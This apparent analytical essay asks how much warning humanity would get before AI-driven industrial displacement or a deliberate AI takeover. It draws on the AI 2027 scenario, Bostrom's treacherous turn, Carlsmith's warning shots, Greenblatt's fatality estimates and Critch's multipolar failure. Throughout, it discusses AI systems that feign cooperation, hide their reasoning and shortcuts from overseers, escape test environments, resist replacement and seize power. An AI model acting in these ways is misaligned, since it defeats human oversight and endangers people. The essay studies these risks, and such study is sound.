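Opposition to data centres in the United States has grown quickly. Data Center Watch, which tracks local disputes, found that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*, 2026). The second quarter added another 45 projects worth $68 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that a different firm counted 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Because that count excludes delays, the lower total doesn't mean that opposition is fading.

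Local governments also passed 173 moratoriums, or temporary bans, in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, 2026). In November, voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots (National Law Review, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). The technology industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an activist group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues worry that companies could use their wealth to weaken public resistance, but in these votes the industry's spending evidently wasn't enough to defeat most of the limits.

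Some communities now avoid the usual delay between warning sign and response by acting before they have a project to oppose. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached its neighbours, and that Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres until 2031 without having received a proposal.

Yet total data centre construction has hardly slowed. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoriums, leaving out a statewide pause in Texas, and expected delays to only three projects, totalling 2.3 GW. Most of the bans did not affect the project's site, permit or timeline, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come online in 2027, so the delayed projects amount to about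 6% of one year's growth. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm in *Datacenters 2027*, forecast 50 GW for that year and counted more than 24 GW already at an advanced stage of construction.

*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the consultancy Rystad Energy, reaches a similar conclusion. If state pauses lasted an extra year, Rystad expects that the US would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a difference of about three months of building at its forecast growth rate. Only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval, and state laws often protect projects that are already approved. Pauses can also end quickly. Texas stopped issuing permits in September and resumed in November.

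These firms sell forecasts to the industry and its investors, and they could be too optimistic about construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that developers may complete only half of the planned capacity in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. But the reasons for this shortfall include shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid connections as well as local opposition. Rystad likewise finds that slow construction delays far more capacity than the pauses do.

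The published totals don't show whether developers move blocked projects elsewhere. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that a facility refused in one place "simply goes elsewhere", because people still want the computing. xAI's move to Mississippi fits this argument. But moving gets harder as restrictions spread. More than half of Maryland's 24 counties now have a moratorium, New York has a statewide one, and the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals within a single week in September, according to ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’*. Google has also had to halt work on two sites in Finland. Companies could still build in countries that welcome them, unless governments agreed on an international limit.

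Financial requirements may last longer than bans. From January, Virginia will require large electricity users to commit to the grid for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or $1.5 billion for a 1-GW site. This would discourage speculative projects, but a very profitable industry could easily afford it.

That makes the backlash a weaker guide to whether societies would stop displacement. Most opponents object to their electricity bills, the noise or the use of local water. A machine industry that paid generously for all three might meet little resistance until it had become very large. Local bans can also work against each other. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) lists 222 moratoriums up to April, including bans on solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres. Banning solar farms protects cropland, but it may also lead developers to burn more gas.

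### Could AI speed up the response?

AI could probably shorten the search for evidence. In the ozone case, 11 of the 13 years passed before scientists discovered the ozone hole. A NASA satellite had measured the low ozone values too, but the processing software flagged them as likely errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British team published. A good AI system might have recognised the pattern sooner. It might also have found substitutes for CFCs faster, which would have weakened the manufacturers' case for delay.

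But earlier evidence doesn't guarantee earlier action. The Canadian company BlueDot used AI to scan news reports and flagged the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019, but most governments waited until March to act. Even if AI had eliminated those 11 years, negotiating the ozone treaty would still have taken 28 months, long enough for an industry that doubles every year to grow fivefold. AI can draft a treaty in minutes, but governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it, and courts and voters would still need time to consider their decisions.

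Companies would have the same tools for writing permit applications and fighting lawsuits. Faster institutions might also approve projects faster. Mississippi's regulator approved 41 permanent turbines for xAI three weeks after a public hearing where nobody spoke in favour of them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC).

If electricity use doubled every year instead of every 23 years, governments would also have to act 23 times faster to limit growth during each response to what it is now. Getting from the ozone hypothesis to a treaty took 13 years, and would have to take less than seven months. Even the crackdown on illegal CFC-11 took longer than that, and it relied on a ban that governments had agreed years earlier.

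## How much warning would a deliberate takeover give?

A deliberate takeover could give people years of warning or none at all, because a system planning one would have a reason to look cooperative until it could win. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario of such a takeover. In it, researchers at the AI company have three or four months between the first serious evidence and the end of human control, and the public has about a month less warning.

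An AI system that sought power might actively undermine people's efforts to find and stop it, which pollution can't do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws this contrast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where he writes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". Similarly, the makers of illegal CFC-11 concealed what they were doing, but scientists could still measure the gas in the air.

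Carlsmith therefore considers power-seeking the most obvious way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe by accident. Systems that don't seek power can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. Global warming is a difficult case for this argument, because people noticed it long ago and still haven't stopped it.

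### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, then turns on people without warning once it is strong enough.

Bostrom explains why people's earlier experience could mislead them. In his scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians at first. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Real data supports this conclusion, and the people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment and release it after it behaves well. But this system is clever enough to take over, and from that point more intelligence makes it more dangerous.

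A simple calculation shows how little good behaviour can prove. Suppose that testers give a new system a 70% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being unsafe in a way that their tests would reveal, and a 10% chance of being unsafe but able to behave well throughout the tests. If it passes, they can rule out the second possibility. The chance that it is safe is then

s / (s + m) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 87.5%

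where s is the original chance that it is safe and m is the chance that it is only imitating a safe system. Another hundred tests of the same kind would leave the figure at 87.5%, because an imitator would pass those as well. To become more confident, the testers would need evidence that an imitator couldn't produce, such as a reliable way to read the system's goals from its internal workings.

Even reading an AI system's plans might not reveal a plot, because there might not be one yet. Bostrom imagines an AI system with the goal of making its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving good advice and earning money. Then it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more reliably. Inspectors who had read all its earlier plans would have found nothing sinister, although they might have noticed that the goal was badly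 chosen.

A dangerous system could also let its developers switch it off. Bostrom points out that if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals, it would lose little by cooperating.

### Would smaller failures raise the alarm?

People might get some warning from less capable systems. Weaker systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when people will catch them, so they should misbehave more often when they can be caught. Carlsmith calls these failures *warning shots*. They include lying to people, breaking out of a closed environment and gaining access to resources without permission. The earlier they happen, the more time researchers have to work out what went wrong.

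Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects warning shots to be enough if AI improves gradually. Garfinkel thinks people should notice their systems failing in strange ways well before the failures become catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building them. Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic, partly because developers' attempts to fix a problem might hide it instead. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that people can detect.

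Google reported in October 2026 that penalising a model for the shortcuts it stated made unstated ones more common. Anyone who relied on the model's own account could have thought it was improving.

The result only partly supports Carlsmith's concern. Taking a shortcut on a task is very different from planning to seize power, and the penalty could have had this effect even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone.

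Carlsmith also expects warning shots to become rarer as systems become more capable, even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. A system that understands why power is useful may soon understand why it should avoid getting caught, since both require similar knowledge of the world. Systems might therefore seek power openly only briefly, or never. People might conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence and that progress had fixed them.

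Even clear warnings might not stop everyone. Some developers would think the risk was low, and others would accept it for profit or to stay ahead of a rival. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, but acknowledges the comparison has limits. The harm from an AI system could be immediate and easy to trace to its developer, who might be among the victims, and companies can withdraw a faulty product quickly.

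### A takeover by date

*AI 2027* shows how a takeover might look to people with different amounts of information. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario as their best guess about the next few years, using trends, expert comments and about 25 role-playing exercises. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its AI research. The scenario has two endings, and the table summarises the "race" ending, in which humans lose.

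| Date in the story | People at OpenBrain | US government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Find that their new model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped | A few dozen officials know what the model can do | Has only older models |
| July and August 2027 | Struggle to keep up with research done mostly by AI | Draws up plans for an AI system that escapes control | Gets a weaker version of the best model |
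| September 2027 | Circulate a memo on signs that their latest system, Agent-4, is working against them | Is uneasy about the speed of progress | Has never heard of Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | Ask for a halt to all use of Agent-4 | Joins a committee that votes 6–4 to continue | Reads about the leaked memo in the press |
| November and December 2027 | Give more freedom to a successor that Agent-4 designed | Rejects China's offer of a pause | Enjoys new apps and a booming economy |
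| 2028 and 2029 | Nominally supervise the AI | Almost always follows its advice | Sees robots and factories multiply |
| Early 2030 | Have no control | Lets industry expand into areas where people live | Could see the pollution but cannot stop it |

In the AI 2027 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, humans lose the ability to intervene around the end of 2027. AI 2027 describes December as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Nothing dramatic happens that month, and life seems to most people to be getting better. Over the next two years the predicted disasters don't happen, and people mock those who warned of them. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, about two and a half years after humans lost the ability to intervene.

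OpenBrain's researchers therefore have three or four months of warning after the memo, and the public has two or three after the leak. Industrial pollution gives no useful warning in this story, because it becomes a serious problem only after humans have lost control.

The response to the leak is fast by historical standards. In October, Congress demands testimony, foreign governments call for a pause, and the White House sets up an oversight committee. The committee could have acted in time, but each warning sign could have an innocent explanation, and a long pause could cost the United States its lead because a Chinese company is only two months behind. The committee decides against a pause, though two changed votes would have reversed the decision. In the scenario's other ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down.

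The dates in the story are much less certain than they look. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. They also thought the rapid progress of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Dividing or multiplying the researchers' warning time by five gives a range of about three weeks to a year and a half.

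Competition could also affect the time available. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong rivals only one month behind, which is closer to how the AI industry looked at the start of 2026. A company with a one-month lead would find it even harder to stop and investigate an ambiguous warning.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that AI systems will stop reasoning in text that people can read. They write that if the systems that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, people would notice bad goals much more easily, and the story would be more hopeful. But people would lose this warning if training made the written reasoning less honest.

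### What outsiders can see

As in *AI 2027*, the strongest real systems are not public. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an investigation at Anthropic, a leading AI company, by METR, an independent group that assesses risks from AI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for three models better than any available to the public. It estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that about 80% of the speedup came from using AI in research.

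The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind these numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, which the company said could have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. The public therefore has more information than in the story, where people learn about the danger only from a leak, but it has to trust METR's judgement.

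In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, in which OpenBrain's systems can double the speed of its research by about January 2027. The two measures are not quite the same, because the scenario counts improvements in training methods, while METR looked at how quickly finished models improved on tasks that are easy to measure.

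### Reasons to expect more warning

Some AI systems might try to seize power too early. A system that expected its developers to replace it within months with a model that had different goals couldn't wait until success was certain. It might act on a poor chance of success because it would have no chance later. A failed attempt would give everyone else very strong evidence of the danger.

People could also stop a takeover at many stages. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path from a dangerous system to a permanent catastrophe into six steps, including harm in the outside world, its spread, failed human intervention and failed recovery. They argue that each step needs its own explanation, since evidence for one doesn't establish the rest. If each step had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 64 chance. But the steps may not be independent. A capable system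 could wait until all of them looked likely to succeed, and a single weakness, such as dependence on the same AI for monitoring and defence, could undermine several safeguards at once.

AI needs chips, electricity and repairs, and people still do nearly all the work of providing them. A system that killed its human workers today would soon lose its power supply, so it would have a strong reason to wait until robots could replace them. Large data centres and robot factories are hard to conceal, so the number of capable robots is a useful sign of how soon AI could manage without people.

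Robots would be a poor sign of what an AI system intended, though. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, with permission from the government and enthusiastic support from investors. Everyone can see the factories, but they look like an economic success. An AI system might also gain control of governments long before it could do without human labour, and the robots would then come too late to serve as a warning.

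People may have better defences by then. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a blog post, objects that the scenario gives one side enormous new powers while leaving everyone else with roughly today's technology. It argues that if defenders also had very capable AI, an attack meant to kill everyone would be far from certain to work. Rival AI systems might also expose a plot. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese system recognises what OpenBrain's AI is doing, but makes a deal with it against humans. Whether rival systems exposed a plot or joined it would depend heavily on whether any of the defenders' AI systems were trustworthy.

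Companies have already disclosed incidents that resemble Carlsmith's warning shots. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations into both companies in December or possibly January. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their yearly sales.

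These incidents are evidence that AI agents can leave a test environment and do real damage outside it. The published accounts describe break-ins, which fall far short of an attempt to gain lasting power. People could also discover and trace what the systems did, so the incidents can't show how often a more careful system would escape notice.

The companies' willingness to disclose these incidents is encouraging, but the official response has been slow. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked the companies for more information in October because it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The law may not apply. It exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). OpenAI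 responded sooner. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers spent on safety work grew by 77% between January and September, and that growth picked up after the company responded to the Hugging Face incident.

### Comparing the clocks

AI is improving faster than automated industry could grow at first. METR measures progress by *time horizon*, the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It had risen from around an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

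At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, while an industry with a one-year doubling time doubles. In the 28 months between the discovery of the ozone hole and the treaty, task length would have grown about 220-fold and the industry about fivefold.

The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't enough to estimate how much warning people would have, which also depends on how many doublings separate the first sign from the limit. Physics sets a rough limit for waste heat, but nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could take over, or whether task length is the right measure. A system that can complete very long tasks might be loyal, and a less capable one might gain power because people handed it over.

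Another weakness of time horizons is that equal multiples don't always represent equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship was more consistent above half an hour.

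The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The estimated horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but horizons grow so fast that this would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

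Tests with clear right answers may also exaggerate what AI can do on other tasks. METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Inside OpenAI, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which implies a time horizon of roughly three hours for real work, far below 27 hours. If both horizons grew at METR's rate, the one for real work would lag by about 11 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is widening and that forecasts such as *AI 2027* greatly overestimate the length of real tasks AI can complete.

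OpenAI's figures still show rapid progress. In March, its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, though it would have almost quadrupled at METR's rate.

Fast AI progress matters most for warning shots, the failed attempts to gain power that people could notice. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems start trying to gain power when their time horizon reaches 100 hours, but can't reliably hide it until 400 hours. People would then have two doublings, or about seven months, to see failed attempts. If real-world progress were half as fast, they would have 14 months. But if AI systems could hide their attempts from the start, as Carlsmith fears they might, slower progress would give people no extra time to see them.

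## Would the damage come before or after humans lost control?

Environmental damage can warn people only if it appears while they can still act. The warning times for waste heat and farmland ran from the first clear sign to serious harm, which assumes that people keep control throughout. If they could lose control earlier, the warning time ends at whichever date comes first:

W = min(tH, tC) − tS

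The warning time, W, runs from when the sign appears (tS) to when it becomes too late to prevent serious harm (tH) or when people lose the ability to intervene (tC), whichever comes first. If energy use doubled every year, warming from waste heat would rise from 1 K to 12 K in 3.7 years, ignoring the ocean's delay. If people lost control one year after warming reached 1 K, they would have only one year to act. If they lost control before it reached 1 K, W would be negative and the warming would come too late to serve as a warning.

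In *AI 2027*, pollution becomes serious only after humans have lost control. Other researchers expect people to lose control without a takeover, or to fight back before the damage becomes that serious. Some doubt that industry could make the Earth lethally hot by accident.

### If a takeover comes first

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AI systems had already seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. Greenblatt, who calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, guesses that about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction.

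Even after a deliberate AI takeover, most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimates comes from industrial expansion, which would kill people as a side effect. Greenblatt gives expansion a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. Killing during or just after the takeover adds about 5% to the chance of extinction, and AI systems that actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition add about 4%.

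The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how much the AI systems would care about people. If they didn't care at all and had no outside reason to keep people alive, Greenblatt expects everyone to die, probably because industry would boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But very slight concern might be enough to prevent this, because sparing humans would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A civilisation that expected to spread through space for billions of years would lose less than a billionth of its eventual resources by sparing them.

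Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a slight concern at about 85%. It could come from training, or from the prospect of trading with aliens who would pay for human survival. There is a 20% chance that a slight concern would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and works is

0.85 × 0.8 = 68%

That leaves roughly a 30% chance of mass death. Greenblatt lowers it to 25% because the systems might care a good deal about people or might not want to expand quickly.

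People might survive without a livable planet, since systems that cared only slightly about them might keep them in a shelter while destroying everything outside it. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources, though Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of those available in the long run.

Rivalry between AI systems could make even a short delay expensive. A single system that waited a month would still get almost everything it wanted. But if several systems were racing for the same land, metals and energy, one that waited would fall behind by a factor of

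2^(delay / doubling time)

A month's delay would leave a system's rival with 6% more industry if industry doubled every year, twice as much if it doubled every month, and about 20 times as much if it doubled every week. If protecting people permanently made one system grow 5% more slowly, it would have only half as much industry as its rival after the rival's industry had doubled 20 times. The rival could use its lead to win a war or claim most of what was left, so even a system that wanted to spare people might decide not to.

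The systems could avoid this by agreeing to share resources, but the agreement wouldn't have to protect humans. In one version of Critch's production web, three automated organisations divide the Earth and the space above it between them to avoid conflict. People still die as each organisation covers its share with factories.

Greenblatt lists two other ways slight concern could fail. A system might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long, though an impatient system would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people. Or a system might never act on something that mattered so little to it, much as large organisations neglect tiny priorities.

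A reader of the Redwood Research notes accepts most of this reasoning but puts the chance that an AI system would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argues that teaching a system to value actual people would take most of the work needed to make it safe, and that developers who had done this would probably have prevented the takeover. A system that had learned to value people imperfectly might prefer simulated humans who praised it all day. Replacing 85% with the reader's figure in the same multiplication gives an 8 to 12% chance that slight concern would save people, which raises the chance of mass death to around 90%.

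Nobody has a good way to settle this disagreement, but it doesn't affect the value of environmental warnings. People would see the damage only after they had lost the power to prevent it, whether the chance of mass death is 25% or 90%.

The damage could come before humans lost control. An industrial explosion requires machines that can do the work, but they don't have to be in charge. Governments could start an explosion, for instance to win an arms race, using AI systems that did exactly as they were told. Waste heat would then build up and farmland would disappear while people still controlled the factories. Greenblatt's estimates don't cover this case because they begin after a takeover.

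### If control drains away first

People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and they switch from banks, which are too slow for them, to digital currencies that leave regulators no paper trail.

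Meanwhile, people get plenty of cheap goods. This makes it hard to sue the companies or break them up, because courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' own directors can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, the factories are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life. Farmland and drinking water run out only after that.

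Critch varies the story to show that its ending doesn't depend on who does what. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, so regulators have much better information. But countries with looser rules boom, and the others relax their rules or lose influence. Some people ask for a shutdown, and governments find they could enforce one only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

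Critch calls such a process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it keeps going no matter who carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Similarly, shutting down one company or correcting one AI system might not change where the economy was heading, because competitors would take over the work.

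The fastest version takes months. Automated organisations begin building their own facilities within half a year, and give away houses, cars and yachts to keep people happy. Some officials worry, but they respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the change seems beneficial. In the second year, each factory takes six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so the number of factories doubles about every nine hours. Davidson and Hadshar inferred slower doubling times, of days or weeks, from animals, so the slower versions are more believable. People have years to act in those versions, but no obvious reason to do so.

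The stories leave some important steps unexplained. Critch doesn't say why governments would let companies fortify their factories, even though the fortifications would be an unmistakable sign of trouble. People may also turn against an industry much earlier than they do in the story. American voters have begun to turn against data centres, but their votes have hardly slowed construction, which fits Critch's account of competition between places.

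Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily", mainly because people could lose the means of stopping it even if they noticed. Governments have always needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If taxes came from AI companies and machines did the policing, strikes would do the government little harm, and it could detect and break up protests before they grew.

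States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped to create them. Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, though, and no country has yet reached the point of needing them for none of these.

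Some remedies could make the problem worse. If the government supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, people would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economy would then serve people only as long as the state did.

### Signs that would come earlier

If people lost control in this way, the first signs would show up in offices and parliaments. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research institute RAND, Benjamin Boudreaux warns that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose the ability to decide their own future. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled how groups make decisions as AI systems join them, tracking how many humans and how many AI systems belonged to the coalitions that could settle a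 question.

Humans can lose influence over a decision when organisations automate it completely, give AI systems a say in it, or let AI systems choose which options people see. The last would be the hardest to notice, because a committee could vote freely on every proposal without learning which proposals the AI had left out.

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks each system handles. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. These figures could start to change years before farmland disappeared. But a falling override rate might mean either that people had stopped thinking about the recommendations or that the software had become more accurate. People could find out which by checking a random sample of decisions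 without the software's help, as long as enough of them still had the skill.

Faster economic growth would probably come too late to serve as a warning, as Kokotajlo argues. Suppose automated firms produce 0.1% of world output and double in size every year. In the first year they add 0.1 percentage points to world growth, too little to notice among the usual ups and downs. They don't add three points, enough to double today's growth rate, until the sixth year. By then they have grown more than 30-fold, but are still only about 3% of the economy.

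An AI system's power doesn't have to be proportional to its economic output. A system that wrote most of the world's software, or advised most of its generals, could have enormous influence while contributing very little to measured growth.

Energy use would change even later. In Binder's model, electricity output takes about four years to double after machines become able to do every job in the supply chain. AI systems that capable might already be able to take over, and they would have about four years to do so before electricity output doubled.

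Kokotajlo's argument is weaker if AI systems would first need their own robots and power stations, because building them would speed up growth while humans could still refuse to cooperate. But the systems might gain control while people still worked for them.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička objects to gradual scenarios mainly because people might not stand by while industry ruined their surroundings. As historical examples, Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods and broke the machines that were replacing them in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes and deliberately corrupting training data.

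Jedlička also points out that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. They would face opposition from people whose jobs and investments depended on AI. This could lead to a conflict among humans before one between humans and machines. Critch's version with the civil war also includes such a conflict, so the two disagree more about when opposition would come and whether it could win than about whether there would be any.

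The precedents are better evidence that people would resist than that they would succeed. Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking machines punishable by death, and the textile industry kept automating. Some of those human soldiers could have refused their orders. If machines replaced soldiers, a revolt on the same scale would be less likely to succeed.

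Differences between countries might help more. Jedlička doubts that AI would spread everywhere in the same way, because Europe, China and the United States have different institutions. If one region lost its farmland to solar panels, people elsewhere could take the famine as a warning and restrict their own industry. This wouldn't work as well for waste heat or carbon dioxide, which would also warm the countries that had restricted their industry.

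A stronger version of the objection is that industry would rarely kill billions of people as bystanders. If people learned that the oceans were going to boil, they would attack the power stations responsible. They might win while the machines still depended on humans. If they lost, their attacks would have given the AI systems a reason to kill them deliberately, and systems that could defeat every army could probably find the survivors too. Displacement would therefore end early or turn into a war of extermination, and would rarely kill half of humanity through side effects while the rest lived on.

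This argument is persuasive for boiling oceans, but much less so for hunger. During the Irish famine of the 1840s and early 1850s, about a million people died while merchants continued to export food, sometimes with soldiers guarding the convoys. People rioted, but the starving were weak, poor and scattered, and they never threatened the government. Famine caused by rising land prices would also reach different regions at different times, so there might never be a single moment when everyone realised they had to fight.

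If people would resist, visible damage is a more valuable warning, because it could unite people who had disagreed about AI. But the damage would have to appear while governments still needed human soldiers and workers. After that, the same damage might cause just as much anger but put far less pressure on anyone in power.

### Could industry make the planet lethal by accident?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the same institute as Boudreaux, doubts that AI could wipe out humanity unintentionally. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how a team of three looked for any way AI could kill everyone. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

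Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI systems fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, though a combination of diseases might kill more. The team thinks ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles.

But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. The team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer nevertheless writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI system would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the relevant factories or weapons, the ability to deceive people for long enough, and a way to keep running after humans were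 gone.

The published report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states its conclusion more narrowly. In the three scenarios it examined, extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). According to The Sociable's summary of the reasoning about gases, releasing enough of them would require hiding the work from human observers, which nobody does unintentionally.

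A rough calculation supports Vermeer on these gases. One of the most powerful is sulphur hexafluoride, which electricity companies use as insulation in high-voltage switches. About 9,000 tonnes of it escape each year. If leaks doubled annually, the total would reach 300 million tonnes in 14 to 15 years. If waste heat from fuel or nuclear power grew at the same rate, it would cause 12 K of warming in about ten years, or sooner with feedbacks. Accidental leaks of this gas would therefore reach the team's threshold only after industry had made much of the planet too hot.

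The threshold may even be too low. By standard estimates of the gas's strength, 300 million tonnes would add 6 to 7 W/m², enough for around 5 to 6 K of warming. Reaching 12 K would take at least twice as much gas, so the leaks would have to double once more.

The answer is less clear for refrigerants. Fridges, air conditioners and other sources release roughly half a million tonnes a year of gases called HFCs. They cause less warming per tonne than sulphur hexafluoride, but their emissions start much higher. If those emissions doubled every year, they would cause 12 K of warming in about 11 years, almost as soon as waste heat would. But governments agreed in 2016 to phase HFCs down, and that agreement would prevent this for as long as they could enforce it.

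A deliberate attempt would also be hard to hide. Making 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride would take some 480 million tonnes of fluorspar, the main ore of fluorine, or about 50 years of mining at the present rate. A plotter could store the gas and release it all at once to avoid the kind of air sampling that exposed the illegal CFC-11, but the mines, chemical plants and tanks would still be detectable.

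Vermeer's argument doesn't rule out harm from ordinary growth in energy use. Companies could heat the planet without a secret chemical or any wish to hurt anybody, just by each building another profitable power station. Of the four abilities on Vermeer's list, a fully automated industry would already control the factories and be able to run without people. It wouldn't need the goal of causing extinction, and it would need to deceive people only if they were willing and able to stop it.

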